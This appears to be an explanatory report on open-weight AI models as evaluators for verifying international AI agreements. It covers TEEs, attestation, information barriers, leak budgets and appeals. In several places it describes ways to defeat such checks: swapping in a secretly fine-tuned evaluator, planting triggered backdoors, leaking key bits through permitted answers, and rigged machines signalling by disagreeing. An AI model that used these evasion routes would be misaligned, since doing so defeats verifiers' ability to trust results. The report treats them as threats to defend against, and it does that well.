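# Open-weight models as evaluators for international AI verification

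## What is an open-weight evaluator, and why might a treaty use one?

An open-weight evaluator is an AI model that tests other AI models or reads records about them. Anyone can download its trained parameters. It would be used in verification, the part of arms control in which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. As far as public records show, no treaty body uses such an evaluator, and no treaty exists that would call for one. The evidence on whether it would work comes from laboratory prototypes, measurements of what models can do, and about sixty years of weapons inspections.

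Suppose two rival states agree not to deploy any model above a set level of danger, for instance one that could guide a non-specialist through making a biological weapon. One state finishes a new model and declares that it falls below the limit, but the other doubts this. Checking the claim takes thousands of questions and many long trials, more than a visiting team could run and grade by hand, so an AI model has to do part of the work. If the doubting state brings its own best model, the declaring state will suspect that it exaggerates the danger or sends secrets back. If the declaring state supplies the evaluator, the doubting state will expect it to rate the new model as safe even if it isn't. An open-weight model, which both states can download and examine, might address both concerns.

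*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a rule: developers would have to test frontier models for how much they widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and could not deploy them at large scale until they had dealt with any risk judged unmanageable. According to the paper, states must also confirm that declared models were produced as claimed and that nobody is secretly using AI chips, in either known or hidden data centres. An evaluator that grades tests and reads logs could do only part of this checking, because it cannot find a hidden data centre.

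Governments are still some way from agreeing to the arrangement in the thought experiment. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that Washington expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" with Beijing. This would share methods but involve no inspection. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that nine days later President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. It also reports that President Xi urged countries to use open-source AI.

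### Weights, and what a download permits

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs come close to what its developers want. Software runs the model by converting text into numbers, passing them through many layers of arithmetic with the weights, and using the result to choose the next piece of text. Nearly everything that distinguishes one model's abilities from another's is in the file of weights.

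Anyone who has the file of an open-weight model can run it offline on their own machines, without a company logging their use. They can ask it a million questions, including ones that a commercial service would block. They can train it further, either to make it a better evaluator or to test how easily its behaviour changes. They can also inspect the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input, to look for information that its answers do not reveal. The download usually does not include the training data or the code that produced the weights, though developers of fully open models publish those too.

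A closed model's developer keeps the weights and sells access to a service. Outside testers generally get what Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, calls "black box" access, meaning they can ask questions and receive answers but cannot examine the weights, the algorithms or the training data. The filters on a commercial service may also stop a treaty evaluator from testing for skill at hacking, because the evaluator has to discuss hacking to do so.

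The developer of a closed model, or the developer's government, can also cut off access to it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the controls at the end of the month, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). An inspection that depended on either model would have stopped for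 more than two weeks because of an order from one party's government. Neither a developer nor its government can withdraw an open-weight model from a foreign ministry that already has a copy of the weights.

### What the evaluator would do

The "evaluator" is an AI model together with its prompts and tools, and the model it judges is the "model under test." Only the evaluator's weights need to be public, even if the model under test is a closely guarded secret. Technical papers call the state that owns the model under test the "prover" and the state that wants assurance the "verifier." This report calls them the "inspected party" and the "inspecting party."

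An evaluator's simplest job is to run a fixed set of test questions and score the answers. An ordinary program can score multiple-choice answers, so an AI model is needed only when the answers are free text. Prototypes already exist for running such tests between parties that distrust each other. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) runs them inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that keeps its data hidden from the machine's owner and can report which code it is running.

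Fixed questions tend to understate what a model can do, because much of its practical ability appears only when it works through a long task with tools. So an evaluator might also handle elicitation, which means getting the model under test to show the most it can do. The evaluator would wrap the model in a scaffold (software that supplies prompts, tools and memory so that the model can act as an agent), set it a task that takes hours, watch where it gets stuck, and try again with better instructions. This demands far more of the evaluator than marking does, because a weak model can mark a stronger model's answers against an answer key but may be unable to draw out the stronger model's best work.

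An evaluator could instead read records such as training logs, source code, or samples of how people use a deployed model. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes another prototype, an AI auditor that reads a private codebase and gives only yes-or-no answers about it. Finally, the evaluator might combine the evidence and recommend a verdict on whether the tested model crosses the treaty's threshold. This would be only a recommendation because, as Baker and colleagues point out, even a perfectly verified score leaves open whether the technical rule addresses the danger that worried the states. That question needs a separate analysis.

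### Why use software at all

One reason a treaty might use an AI evaluator is that there would be too much activity for people to review. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left the gate. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares that with the present workload of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or between two and three per facility. AI development has no similar physical checkpoint to watch. Two thousand chips running for three months add up to more than four million chip-hours, and would produce more logs than any team of people could read.

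The readers would also be hard to hire. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. They also note that the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 are still largely valid, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. A software inspector can be replaced quickly, but the parties would have to agree on each replacement.

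The other part is memory, since a human inspector who walks through a laboratory remembers what was on the whiteboard. Harack argues that code can be written to retain and transmit only what the job requires, and that all parties can inspect every byte of it. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, similarly argues that a capable AI model could act as a trusted third party between two sides with secrets, if its inputs and outputs are strictly limited and it keeps no memory between uses. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running such models inside TEEs.

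Harack also holds that inspectors can prove code correct for its purpose. That may be feasible for the ordinary software around the evaluator, but it is not currently feasible for the weights. The parties can confirm that they all have the same billions of numbers, but they can't derive a full list of what the model will do from those numbers.

### Authentication and certification

Nuclear inspectors met a version of this problem long ago. To confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, they need a radiation detector, but a detector good enough to confirm it can also reveal the warhead's design. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, name the two assurances that a shared instrument must give. The inspecting party needs authentication, confidence that the reported result reflects the true state of the item.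 The inspected party needs certification, confidence that the instrument releases no sensitive information beyond what was agreed. (Usage varies. PNNL, the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, notes that the IAEA applies "authentication" to the validity of data and speaks of "vulnerability assessment" for equipment.)

The usual solution is an information barrier, which surrounds the detector with layers of hardware, software and procedure that release only an agreed indicator, such as "quantity above threshold". The verdict in the AI dispute is also an agreed, limited output. Both cases have the same problem, because whatever hides the inspected party's secrets also hides the evidence that the result is genuine.

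MacArthur and colleagues found that the design rules for the two assurances overlap heavily. Both sets include simplicity, open design, fully inspectable components, and documentation complete enough for an independent party to replicate the system. Neither side may insert a "black box", meaning any element the other does not fully understand. Either party can veto the design, so one black box is enough to get it rejected. A rival's closed model, accessed through the rival's own service, is clearly a black box.

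Public weights satisfy these rules only in part. Under the test Brotz describes in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, equipment should do only what the parties agreed, and inspectors can check this with two kinds of comparison. In an exact comparison, they match the software on the device, bit for bit, against a trusted copy. In a functional comparison, they work out what a component does and check that against the list of permitted functions. Public weights make the exact comparison easy, because everyone can keep a copy. But the functional comparison has to come first if the copy is to be trusted, and it is much harder, because inspectors mostly can't examine several hundred billion weights for extra functions as they can a circuit diagram.

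For certification, public weights are useful because the evaluator can run inside the inspected party's own facility, without sending secrets to a foreign company's servers. Protecting those secrets then depends on the machine and on how much the evaluator is allowed to report. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most a thousand bits, or 125 bytes. That is only a short sentence of text, but it is enough to hold an encryption key, which is one reason to agree on the questions beforehand.

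To authenticate the evaluator, the inspecting party can test it at home on models whose abilities it already knows and count the errors. It can also ask for a recorded inspection to be repeated somewhere the confidential inputs are safe. It cannot assume that the model on the inspected party's machine is the public one. Brotz treats even off-the-shelf equipment as belonging to whichever party last had sole control of it, and the same caution should apply to a downloaded model.

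### Who inspects whom

How much all this matters depends on who carries out the inspection. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms-control agreements, and at a research sprint in April 2026 Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, used it to sort 99 verification mechanisms, dating from 1959 to 2015, by type of inspector. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 had the parties inspecting each other. In multilateral agreements the parties did so in 53% of cases, a body created by the treaty in 26%, and an existing outside body in 21%. (Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements; Andersson Sundén and colleagues, working from the same 99 mechanisms, count 33.)

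A deal between two AI powers would therefore probably have no neutral inspectorate to vouch for the evaluator. Each state would have to check the evaluator itself, and a model that both can examine is most useful in that situation. Reciprocity helps a little, because the evaluator a state accepts for its rival's models will later judge its own. The lack of an inspectorate would matter most in a dispute like the one above, where one side challenges the other's declaration. Institutional bodies conducted 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the database, though this is a small sample.

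Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a purpose-built inspectorate for any multilateral AI treaty, partly because states find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. The inspectorate could license a closed model as an evaluator or commission its own, but member states would still ask who built it. Smaller members, which have no AI laboratory to consult, could check a public model more easily than a secret one.

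### The case for public weights, and the doubts

A treaty between rival states might use an open-weight model as its evaluator because both states, and any third state with enough computing power, can test it for as long as they like before they sign. Neither can withdraw it afterwards, and if they disagree about a result, they can rerun a specific computation instead of weighing one government's word against another's. If each state used its own closed evaluator, they would get two verdicts in exactly the cases they dispute. They could build a model together, but that would be expensive and they would have to start again when it fell behind, whereas a public model already exists. They could also place a closed model in a data centre that both sides have checked, of the kind that *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) proposes for confidential computations.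 That would protect both sides' secrets, but the state that did not build the model could study it only inside the data centre and on the owner's terms. Public weights are the most direct way to earn both sides' trust, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) expects a "mutually trusted AI system" to be very useful for verifying complex properties without exposing secrets, if AI technology develops favourably.

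There are four doubts about using an open-weight evaluator, mainly to do with authentication. The best public models trail the best closed ones, so the evaluator may be too weak to bring out what the model under test can do. Somebody may have planted behaviour in the weights that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. The inspected party can download the evaluator and practise against it for months. Finally, every capable public model comes from a developer in some country, and a rival country may still distrust the model for that reason after its own experts have searched the weights and found nothing.

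## How would an inspection with a shared open-weight model work?

Researchers have published several designs for such an inspection since January 2025, all with the same basic outline. The two sides agree on a model and on what to ask it. The model reads the inspected party's secrets inside a sealed machine, and only a very short answer comes out. The designs differ over who owns the machine, how short the answer has to be, and what happens when the answer is wrong.

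### A model in place of a trusted third party

The computer scientist Andrew Yao posed a simple version of the problem in 1982. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes to each other. They could both tell a friend, who would announce the answer, but the friend would then know both figures. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov and colleagues replace the friend with a language model and call the arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment. Before either side enters its secret, both agree on the model (the paper suggests Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google), the prompt, and the limits on inputs and outputs. In the millionaires' case, the inputs must be 32-bit whole numbers and the output must be the word "first" or "second".

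An inspection works the same way with messier inputs. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data carelessly, and the company wants to keep its code secret. They agree on a model and a prompt, and the model reads the code and can output only "yes" or "no". Nuclear inspections use the same kind of information barrier, with a radiation detector in place of the language model.

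Shumailov and colleagues list three properties that the environment needs. The first is statelessness, which means that the model keeps nothing from one use to the next, so a secret from one inspection cannot leak into another. The second is explicit control of information flow, which means that the parties fix in advance where data can go and can check that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force. The third is a model that is trustworthy and capable of the task. The paper describes all three as only partly achievable today, and illustrates the full version with an imaginary device. An open model is built into a chip, which the parties X-ray and compare with its blueprints. The chip sits in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, loses its memory when the power is cut, and can output only a number from 1 to 10. Such a device would solve most of the secrecy problem, but it would not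 prevent the model from misjudging the evidence.

Cryptographers can already solve the millionaires' problem without a third party. In secure multi-party computation, the parties jointly compute an agreed function of their private inputs and learn only the result. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The mathematical guarantees of both methods are much stronger than anything a language model can offer. But someone first has to write the question as a circuit, a fixed arrangement of elementary logical operations, and the resources required grow with the size of the circuit.

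Writing a circuit is easy for a small, precise question. Suppose two companies want to know how many age groups they both sell to. With five age groups, each company's list is a row of five ones and zeros, and the circuit needs five simple comparisons and a sum. But nobody knows how to write a practical circuit for "do these records show that the developer hid a dangerous test result?" A language model can at least attempt that question, but the parties can't prove its answer correct, because a question in ordinary language has no exact mathematical meaning.

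Language models can also be bad at questions with exact answers. Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini-1.5-Flash, a small closed model that Google released in 2024, a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points and asked it to check whether a three-colour scheme ever gave two linked points the same colour. It was right 35% of the time and approved 14% of the valid schemes, although it more often wrote correct code for the check. Newer models would probably do much better, but it still makes sense in a treaty for ordinary code to compare dates, scores and version numbers, and for the model to read the text.

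The paper also explains why a design like this favours open models. If the environment runs inside a TEE, the machine can produce an attestation, a signed report of exactly which code and model it has loaded. The report identifies each file by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A party can check a hash only if it has the same file and can compute the hash itself, so in practice full attestation restricts the parties to open models and open-source software. This check doesn't settle whether the parties should believe the machine's report. The paper suggests a partial way around the restriction, in which a public model reads the private components and gives assurances about them, but this provides only a "soft guarantee" and still requires a public model.

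In a short commentary, *AIs as Trusted Third Parties* (2025), the security specialist Bruce Schneier also relies on both sides testing the model in their own laboratories first. He called the idea "mostly science fiction today", but prototypes appeared within about a year.

### Four permitted answers

*Agentic Witnessing*, by Antony Rowstron of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, describes the prototype with the most detailed results. Before the audit begins, the inspected party computes a hash of every file and gives the list of hashes to the AI auditor, which runs inside a TEE. The auditor can then list, search or read the files. If it receives a file that doesn't match its hash, the audit stops. The inspecting party sends questions one at a time, and a fixed filter lets out only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so the inspecting party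 never receives an explanation. The auditor's reasoning goes into a log that only the inspected party can decrypt, in case it later has to defend itself.

The filter sets a calculable limit on how much information can leak. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice between four answers carries at most two. *K* questions with *A* permitted answers each reveal at most *K* × log₂*A* bits, so a hundred questions with four permitted answers each reveal at most 100 × 2 = 200 bits, or 25 bytes. Rowstron's budget of 40 questions gives a limit of 80 bits. The limit holds even if the inspecting party tricks the auditor or someone has tampered with the auditor's weights, because the filter is ordinary code that checks every answer before releasing it.

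The harm from leaking 200 bits depends on the secret. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, come to 4 trillion bits, so stealing them this way would take 20 billion inspections. An encryption key is commonly 256 bits. A dishonest inspecting party could ask about the key a piece at a time and learn 200 of its bits. The remaining 56 bits would have about 72 quadrillion possible values, few enough for a state's computers to search. Rowstron's 80 bits would leave 176 unknown, too many for any computer to search, but four such sessions could reveal the whole key. A treaty would therefore have to limit the total number of bits leaked across all inspections. It could also require the inspected party to approve each question in advance, which Rowstron describes as an easy extension.

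The calculation covers only the content of the answers. If the auditor took longer on some questions than others, the delays would also reveal information. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but did not implement this. A hundred questions would then take about 33 hours.

### How reliable the answers were

Rowstron tested the system on 21 published computer science papers with public code, and treated the code as if it were secret. He asked five broad questions about each paper, which gave 105 answers. A second AI agent, on the inspecting side, broke each broad question into smaller ones that the auditor could answer with a single word. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 smaller questions. Seven of the 21 audits needed more than 40, and the one that used 54 could have released 108 bits.

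Two of the broad questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether the paper's results came from the code. The system answered "yes" in 37 of 42 cases, and the other five answers seemed correct to Rowstron when he looked at them. He then gave the system the wrong paper for each codebase, and it answered "no" in all 42 cases, so it could reliably recognise an obvious mismatch.

The remaining questions asked whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Those answers don't depend on which paper accompanies the code, so they should have stayed the same when Rowstron swapped the papers, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron's figure of less than 20% is a share of all 105 answers. The answer about cryptography changed for 8 of the 21 codebases. Rowstron judged most of the changed answers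 to be borderline cases.

This affects how a treaty should word its questions. "Did the developer take adequate precautions?" is much closer to the questions with unstable answers than to the ones about mismatched papers. If one state gets "false" and the other asks again and gets "true", they have something new to argue about. Narrow questions about recorded facts would be safer, but they would also make it easier for a developer to comply with the wording while evading the purpose.

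As a further check, Rowstron gave Gemini CLI, a Google coding assistant, full access to the code and had it review the auditor's answers. It disagreed with 11 of the 105. The auditor had passed one project as complete although, according to Gemini CLI, its source files were empty skeletons. The auditor had also reported flaws in cryptographic code that Gemini CLI did not find. Agreement on the other 94 answers is weak evidence that they are correct, because the auditor also ran on a Gemini model and the two could make the same mistakes. Rowstron did not check every statement by hand.

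The tests also used a closed model as the auditor, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which the system reached over the internet. Rowstron emulated the TEE because his test machine's processor lacked the necessary feature. The paper describes a more private version, with a small open-weight model running entirely inside the TEE, but gives no results for it. Rowstron chose the closed model because it reasoned better. His results therefore show what a strong closed model could do in this role, and an open-weight evaluator's error rate would have to be measured separately.

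### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose two states have signed an agreement with a single rule: before releasing a model, a developer must run an agreed set of biological-weapons tests on it, and may not release it if it scores above the limit. The inspecting party suspects that a developer in the other state tested a weaker version than the one it released.

The two states start by choosing the evaluator. Each downloads several open-weight models and tries them at home on mock test records in which its own experts have planted violations. The states compare how many violations each model misses and how many it reports falsely, agree on one model, and each keep a copy of its weights.

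Next, the parties decide exactly what the evaluator will do. In *Auditor in a box* (Rinberg et al., 2026), both sides sign a plan that sets out every input, computation step and output, including the exact code and prompts. Rinberg and colleagues have published working software that runs such plans in a real TEE, and one example plan uses an open-weight Gemma model with 31 billion parameters. Each party encrypts its data so that only the sealed machine can read it. If either party alters the plan alone, the attestation reveals the change. The last step can be ordinary code that releases only a single bit, whatever the model has written.

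For the biological-weapons rule, the plan might have ordinary code check the scores and dates while the evaluator reads the free-text answers and the testers' notes. The plan would list 100 questions, each with four permitted answers. Rinberg and colleagues compare negotiating a plan to drafting a contract, where one side writes and the other edits. Agreeing on the wording could take months. The states would have to decide, for instance, whether a developer that stopped a test halfway has "run" it.

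The evaluator can judge only what it receives, and a dishonest developer would want to hand over records that show no violations. Cankaya (2026) proposes random sampling to address this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The inspecting party already holds hashes of records from the monitored machines. On the day of the inspection, it picks some of these hashes at random, and the inspected party has to produce the original records. A missing or altered record counts as a failure.

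If a share *p* of the records shows a violation and the inspecting party samples *n* of them, the chance of drawing at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With violations in 1% of the records, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance. But this assumes that the evaluator detects every violation in the sample. If it detects only half of them, the chance of finding one falls to 78%, so a weaker evaluator needs a larger sample. A larger sample doesn't help with kinds of violation that the evaluator cannot detect at all.

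The sampled records then enter an isolated room inside the inspected party's data centre. Cankaya proposes at least three small groups of computers there, built from separately sourced parts. The inspected party trusts one group, the inspecting party trusts another, and a third party trusts the last, so nobody has to trust a rival's chips. Each group receives the same records. "Inspector agents", which are AI models with tools, read the records and judge whether they show a violation. A verdict leaves the room only if the groups agree, and a disagreement starts an investigation.

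That rule creates a small leak of its own, because a rigged machine could disagree on purpose and send out one bit each time. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on how many faults they will tolerate. Cankaya is much stricter about leaks than *Agentic Witnessing* is, and warns that in a room where the machines handle model weights and customer data, "even single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential". The warning is mainly about hidden channels, but a state that worries about so few bits there is unlikely to accept 200 bits through the open channel.

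Agreement between the machines shows that no single machine altered the verdict, but the verdict could still be wrong, because three machines running the same weights on the same records should make the same mistake. The states could catch some of these errors by putting a different open-weight model on each machine. Disagreements would then be common even without tampering, though, so the room would often release nothing.

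Cankaya cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li as an example of an inspector agent. They built a scaffold around Claude, Anthropic's closed model. The agent read measurements from a computer, such as power use, memory and temperature, and judged whether the machine was training or running a model and how large the model was. It also reported its confidence and the signals it had used. A treaty inspection could not copy this directly, because Anthropic would have to hand over Claude's weights for the model to run in the isolated room, and the limit on output would block the confidence figure and the list of signals. The demonstration also used physical measurements, which are a different kind of evidence from a developer's test notes.

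In the example, 99 of the 100 answers raise no concern. The other is "false", in reply to the question "Do the records show that the developer ran every agreed test on the released version?" The developer says this answer is a mistake. After testing, it compressed the model to make it cheaper to run, so the released file has a different hash from the tested one.

### Appealing against the verdict

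Rinberg and colleagues base their appeals process on the idea that if an alarm is false, evidence that would clear the accused party should exist, and that party has every reason to produce it. Within a fixed period, the accused party can submit more context or propose a further question that the other side would accept as fair. The developer in the example submits its compression records and proposes the question "Is the released model the tested model after compression?" The sealed machine judges the appeal under prompts that both sides have signed, which prevents the inspected party from using the appeal to smuggle data out and the inspecting party from using it to widen the search. In the example, the machine answers "true", and the alarm is lifted.

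The process can establish what happened, but not whether the treaty allows it. For example, compression can change a model's behaviour, so the inspecting party might argue that the compressed version needed its own tests. The states would have to settle that argument themselves because it is about what the rule means.

A guilty party could also abuse the appeals process by resubmitting slightly different excuses until one worked. Rinberg and colleagues propose a public log of every appeal, including the failures, so that repeated attempts are visible. When an appeal succeeds, a model inside the machine adds a few words about what changed. This is reasonable for a company auditing a supplier, but in a treaty it would undo the limits on output, because a note of 28 characters can carry as many as 224 bits, more than all hundred answers combined. The states would do better to have the machine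 choose from a short list of reasons.

Appeals also correct only false accusations. A wrongly accused party will appeal, but nobody will appeal when the evaluator wrongly clears a guilty one, because the inspected party is content with the result and the inspecting party never sees the records that would show the mistake. Rinberg and colleagues suggest making the evaluator oversensitive, since appeals can remove the false alarms. That reduces missed violations but causes more disputes.

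False alarms could also help a cheater. One reader of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the online version of Cankaya's paper, objected in a comment that inspector agents would raise so many false alarms that a cheating party could persuade the inspectors to disregard them. In the sample of 300 records, an evaluator that wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent ones would raise about 15 false alarms and at most 3 real ones, and the inspectors would have to be willing to pursue them all. Cankaya says that if an appeal fails, the parties need an agreed series of further disclosures that ends by establishing whether the cause was an error or cheating. The paper does not specify that procedure, partly because it is a political question.

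### What no prototype has shown

No prototype has been used in an inspection between hostile states. Rinberg and colleagues argue that the same procedural problems arise whether an auditor is checking a friendly laboratory or two distrustful states are checking each other. That is plausible for drafting plans and hearing appeals, but it is little evidence of how the system would hold up against a state trying to defeat it. Rowstron's test subjects were researchers who had already published their code and had nothing to hide. When he had the system audit its own code, one question was whether he had made a serious attempt to extract secrets through it. The auditor found an attempt and rated it as low quality. A state could spend years on such an attempt and practise on its own copy of the evaluator.

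A shared evaluator also needs experts on both sides who have tried to break it. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the mainland Chinese community working on AI verification for treaties as "essentially nonexistent". Until that changes, any design that American and British researchers offer Beijing will be one that only their own side has tested.

None of these projects has combined all the necessary parts. Rowstron measured how often the answers were correct, but with a closed model and an emulated TEE. Rinberg and colleagues ran an open-weight model in a real TEE, but on example plans. Cankaya's isolated room with three sets of machines has not been built. The missing result is an error rate for an open-weight evaluator running inside a sealed machine on the kind of records that an AI developer keeps.

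Size and cost may limit which evaluators the parties can use. In the prototype that Schnabl, Hugenroth, Marino and Beresford built for *Attestable Audits*, a fixed test cost 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics chip. In May 2026, the non-profits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a verification workshop for more than 100 researchers and engineers. According to its summary, *AViD Workshop 2026*, current TEEs are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. The summary lists the use of AI models for confidential analysis among the questions for future research.

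These prototypes read records or run fixed tests. None tries elicitation, the slower work of drawing out a model's full ability. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes a way for outside evaluators to study a model's internal computations through a controlled outlet, which would help find abilities that a model conceals in ordinary tests. Without such methods, an inspection under the biological-weapons rule could confirm that the developer ran every test and reported every score honestly, but still miss a dangerous ability that the tests were too weak to bring out.

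## How can each party check that the agreed model was the one that ran?

The inspected party could train a copy of the agreed open-weight model for a few hours to overlook skipped tests, then load that copy into the sealed machine instead of the original so that it answers "true" whatever the developer's records contain. The two models would answer most other questions alike. The inspecting party's own clean download would not help if a different file produced the verdict. The parties can compare hashes of the files, request an attestation from the machine, and replay the run on their own hardware, with each check covering a gap left by the previous one.

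### Hashing the evaluator

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash whether the input is a one-page prompt or 500 gigabytes of weights, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The two states can therefore each hash the model at home and write the result into the agreement, then hash the model again on the day of the inspection and check that it matches.

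The weights are only part of the evaluator. A model with unchanged weights could reach quite different verdicts if an instruction in the prompt were to give the developer the benefit of the doubt. The agreement therefore also needs hashes of the prompts, the scaffold and the software that runs the model.

Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers, and operators may round them to 8 or 4 bits (quantization) to fit the model on fewer chips. Rounding changes the file's hash and slightly changes the model's behavior. If the weights are public, each state can do the rounding itself and check that it gets the same file. For secret weights, *Attestable Audits* proposes that a TEE do the rounding and sign a statement linking the old hash to the new one.

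However, a hash only identifies a file, so it doesn't show which model answered the questions. The inspected party's machine could read the public file from its disk, report the correct hash, and then use the altered copy to answer.

### Attestation, and who signs it

A TEE is meant to prevent that swap. Its processor holds a secret key that the machine's owner cannot extract. When the TEE starts, the processor hashes the firmware and software it loads and signs the list of hashes with the key. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with the expected ones. In *Attestable Audits*, the software inside the TEE also hashes the model, the test code and the test data, runs the test, and produces a signed record that ties those hashes to the result. A cheat would have to break the processor or obtain a false signature to swap the model.

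Beresford and colleagues measured the cost with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80 inside the TEE, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Running the model in the TEE therefore cost 2.2 times as much as on the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as on the graphics chip. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 21.7, but its cost table shows that 21.7 is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the graphics chip.) At 1.84 tokens a second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the TEE, compared with eight minutes on the graphics chip.

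Memory limits also forced the researchers to round the model to 4 bits. It scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on the graphics chip, although that version could also take in more text at once. The researchers expect graphics chips with built-in TEEs to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times. Major powers could probably afford that for a treaty.

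Trust in the manufacturer is a harder problem. Amazon signs the reports from Nitro Enclaves, and a Chinese inspectorate could not rule out that Amazon had signed a false one at the US government's request. American inspectors would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. In the working paper on low-trust verification, Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". Examining the chip may not help. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a circuit by changing only the distribution of chemical impurities in the silicon, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

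Beresford and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the result from the one it trusts. This makes it harder to get a false result accepted, but the secrets are only as safe as the least secure TEE.

### Why honest reruns disagree

In a replay, a party runs the same model on the same input on a machine it trusts and compares the outputs, so the check does not depend on anyone's signature. The party can do this at home with mock records, but for real records it needs such a machine inside the inspected party's isolated room, because those records can't leave.

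Checking a model by rerunning it is difficult because honest reruns often differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers ran one input through the open-weight model Qwen-3-235B 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even with the random choice of words switched off.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in an AI model to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and does the same when it adds the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. A graphics chip splits each long sum into many parts and adds them in an order that depends on the chip's design, the software and how much other work the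 chip is doing. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two candidates are almost tied, and the rest of the text can then diverge completely from that of another run.

*Hawkeye* (2026) warns that an auditor's rerun may therefore not match the original bit for bit, even when the original computation was correct. *EigenAI* (2026) would address this by requiring everyone to use one type of chip, which rival states with separate chip industries would find hard to accept.

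### Recording enough to repeat a run exactly

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that very little of this variation is random. Most of it comes from conditions that the operator could have written down. For an exact replay on Nvidia hardware, the record needs five things:

- **The chip type**, because the design of the silicon fixes the order of the smallest sums.
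- **The exact weights**, in the number format that the operator deployed.
- **The parallel layout**, meaning how the operator divided the model among several chips, both for reading the prompt and for writing the answer.
- **The software versions**, including any custom code. Moving between two older versions of Nvidia's software shifted one model's internal values by 1 to 5%.
- **The batch size at each step**, which is the number of requests that the chip processed together. Only this item changes while the model runs, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

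If the evaluator chooses its words partly at random, the parties also need the random seed (the number that fixes those choices) and the sampling settings.

To test the argument, Cankaya ran a 7-billion-parameter model ten times on each of seven types of Nvidia chip. Within each type, all ten runs gave identical results. Results also matched across two variants of the H100 chip and the newer H200, which uses the same arithmetic units, but they differed from those on the older A100. Some compressed models gave varying results on identical hardware because their software lets parallel parts of the chip add to a running total in whatever order they finish. A treaty could ban such software for the evaluator.

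In another experiment, reported in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 repeated runs on a graphics chip matched word for word, and the paper leaves the exact cause to future work. The parties would therefore have to test their own set-up thoroughly before treating a mismatch as evidence of cheating.

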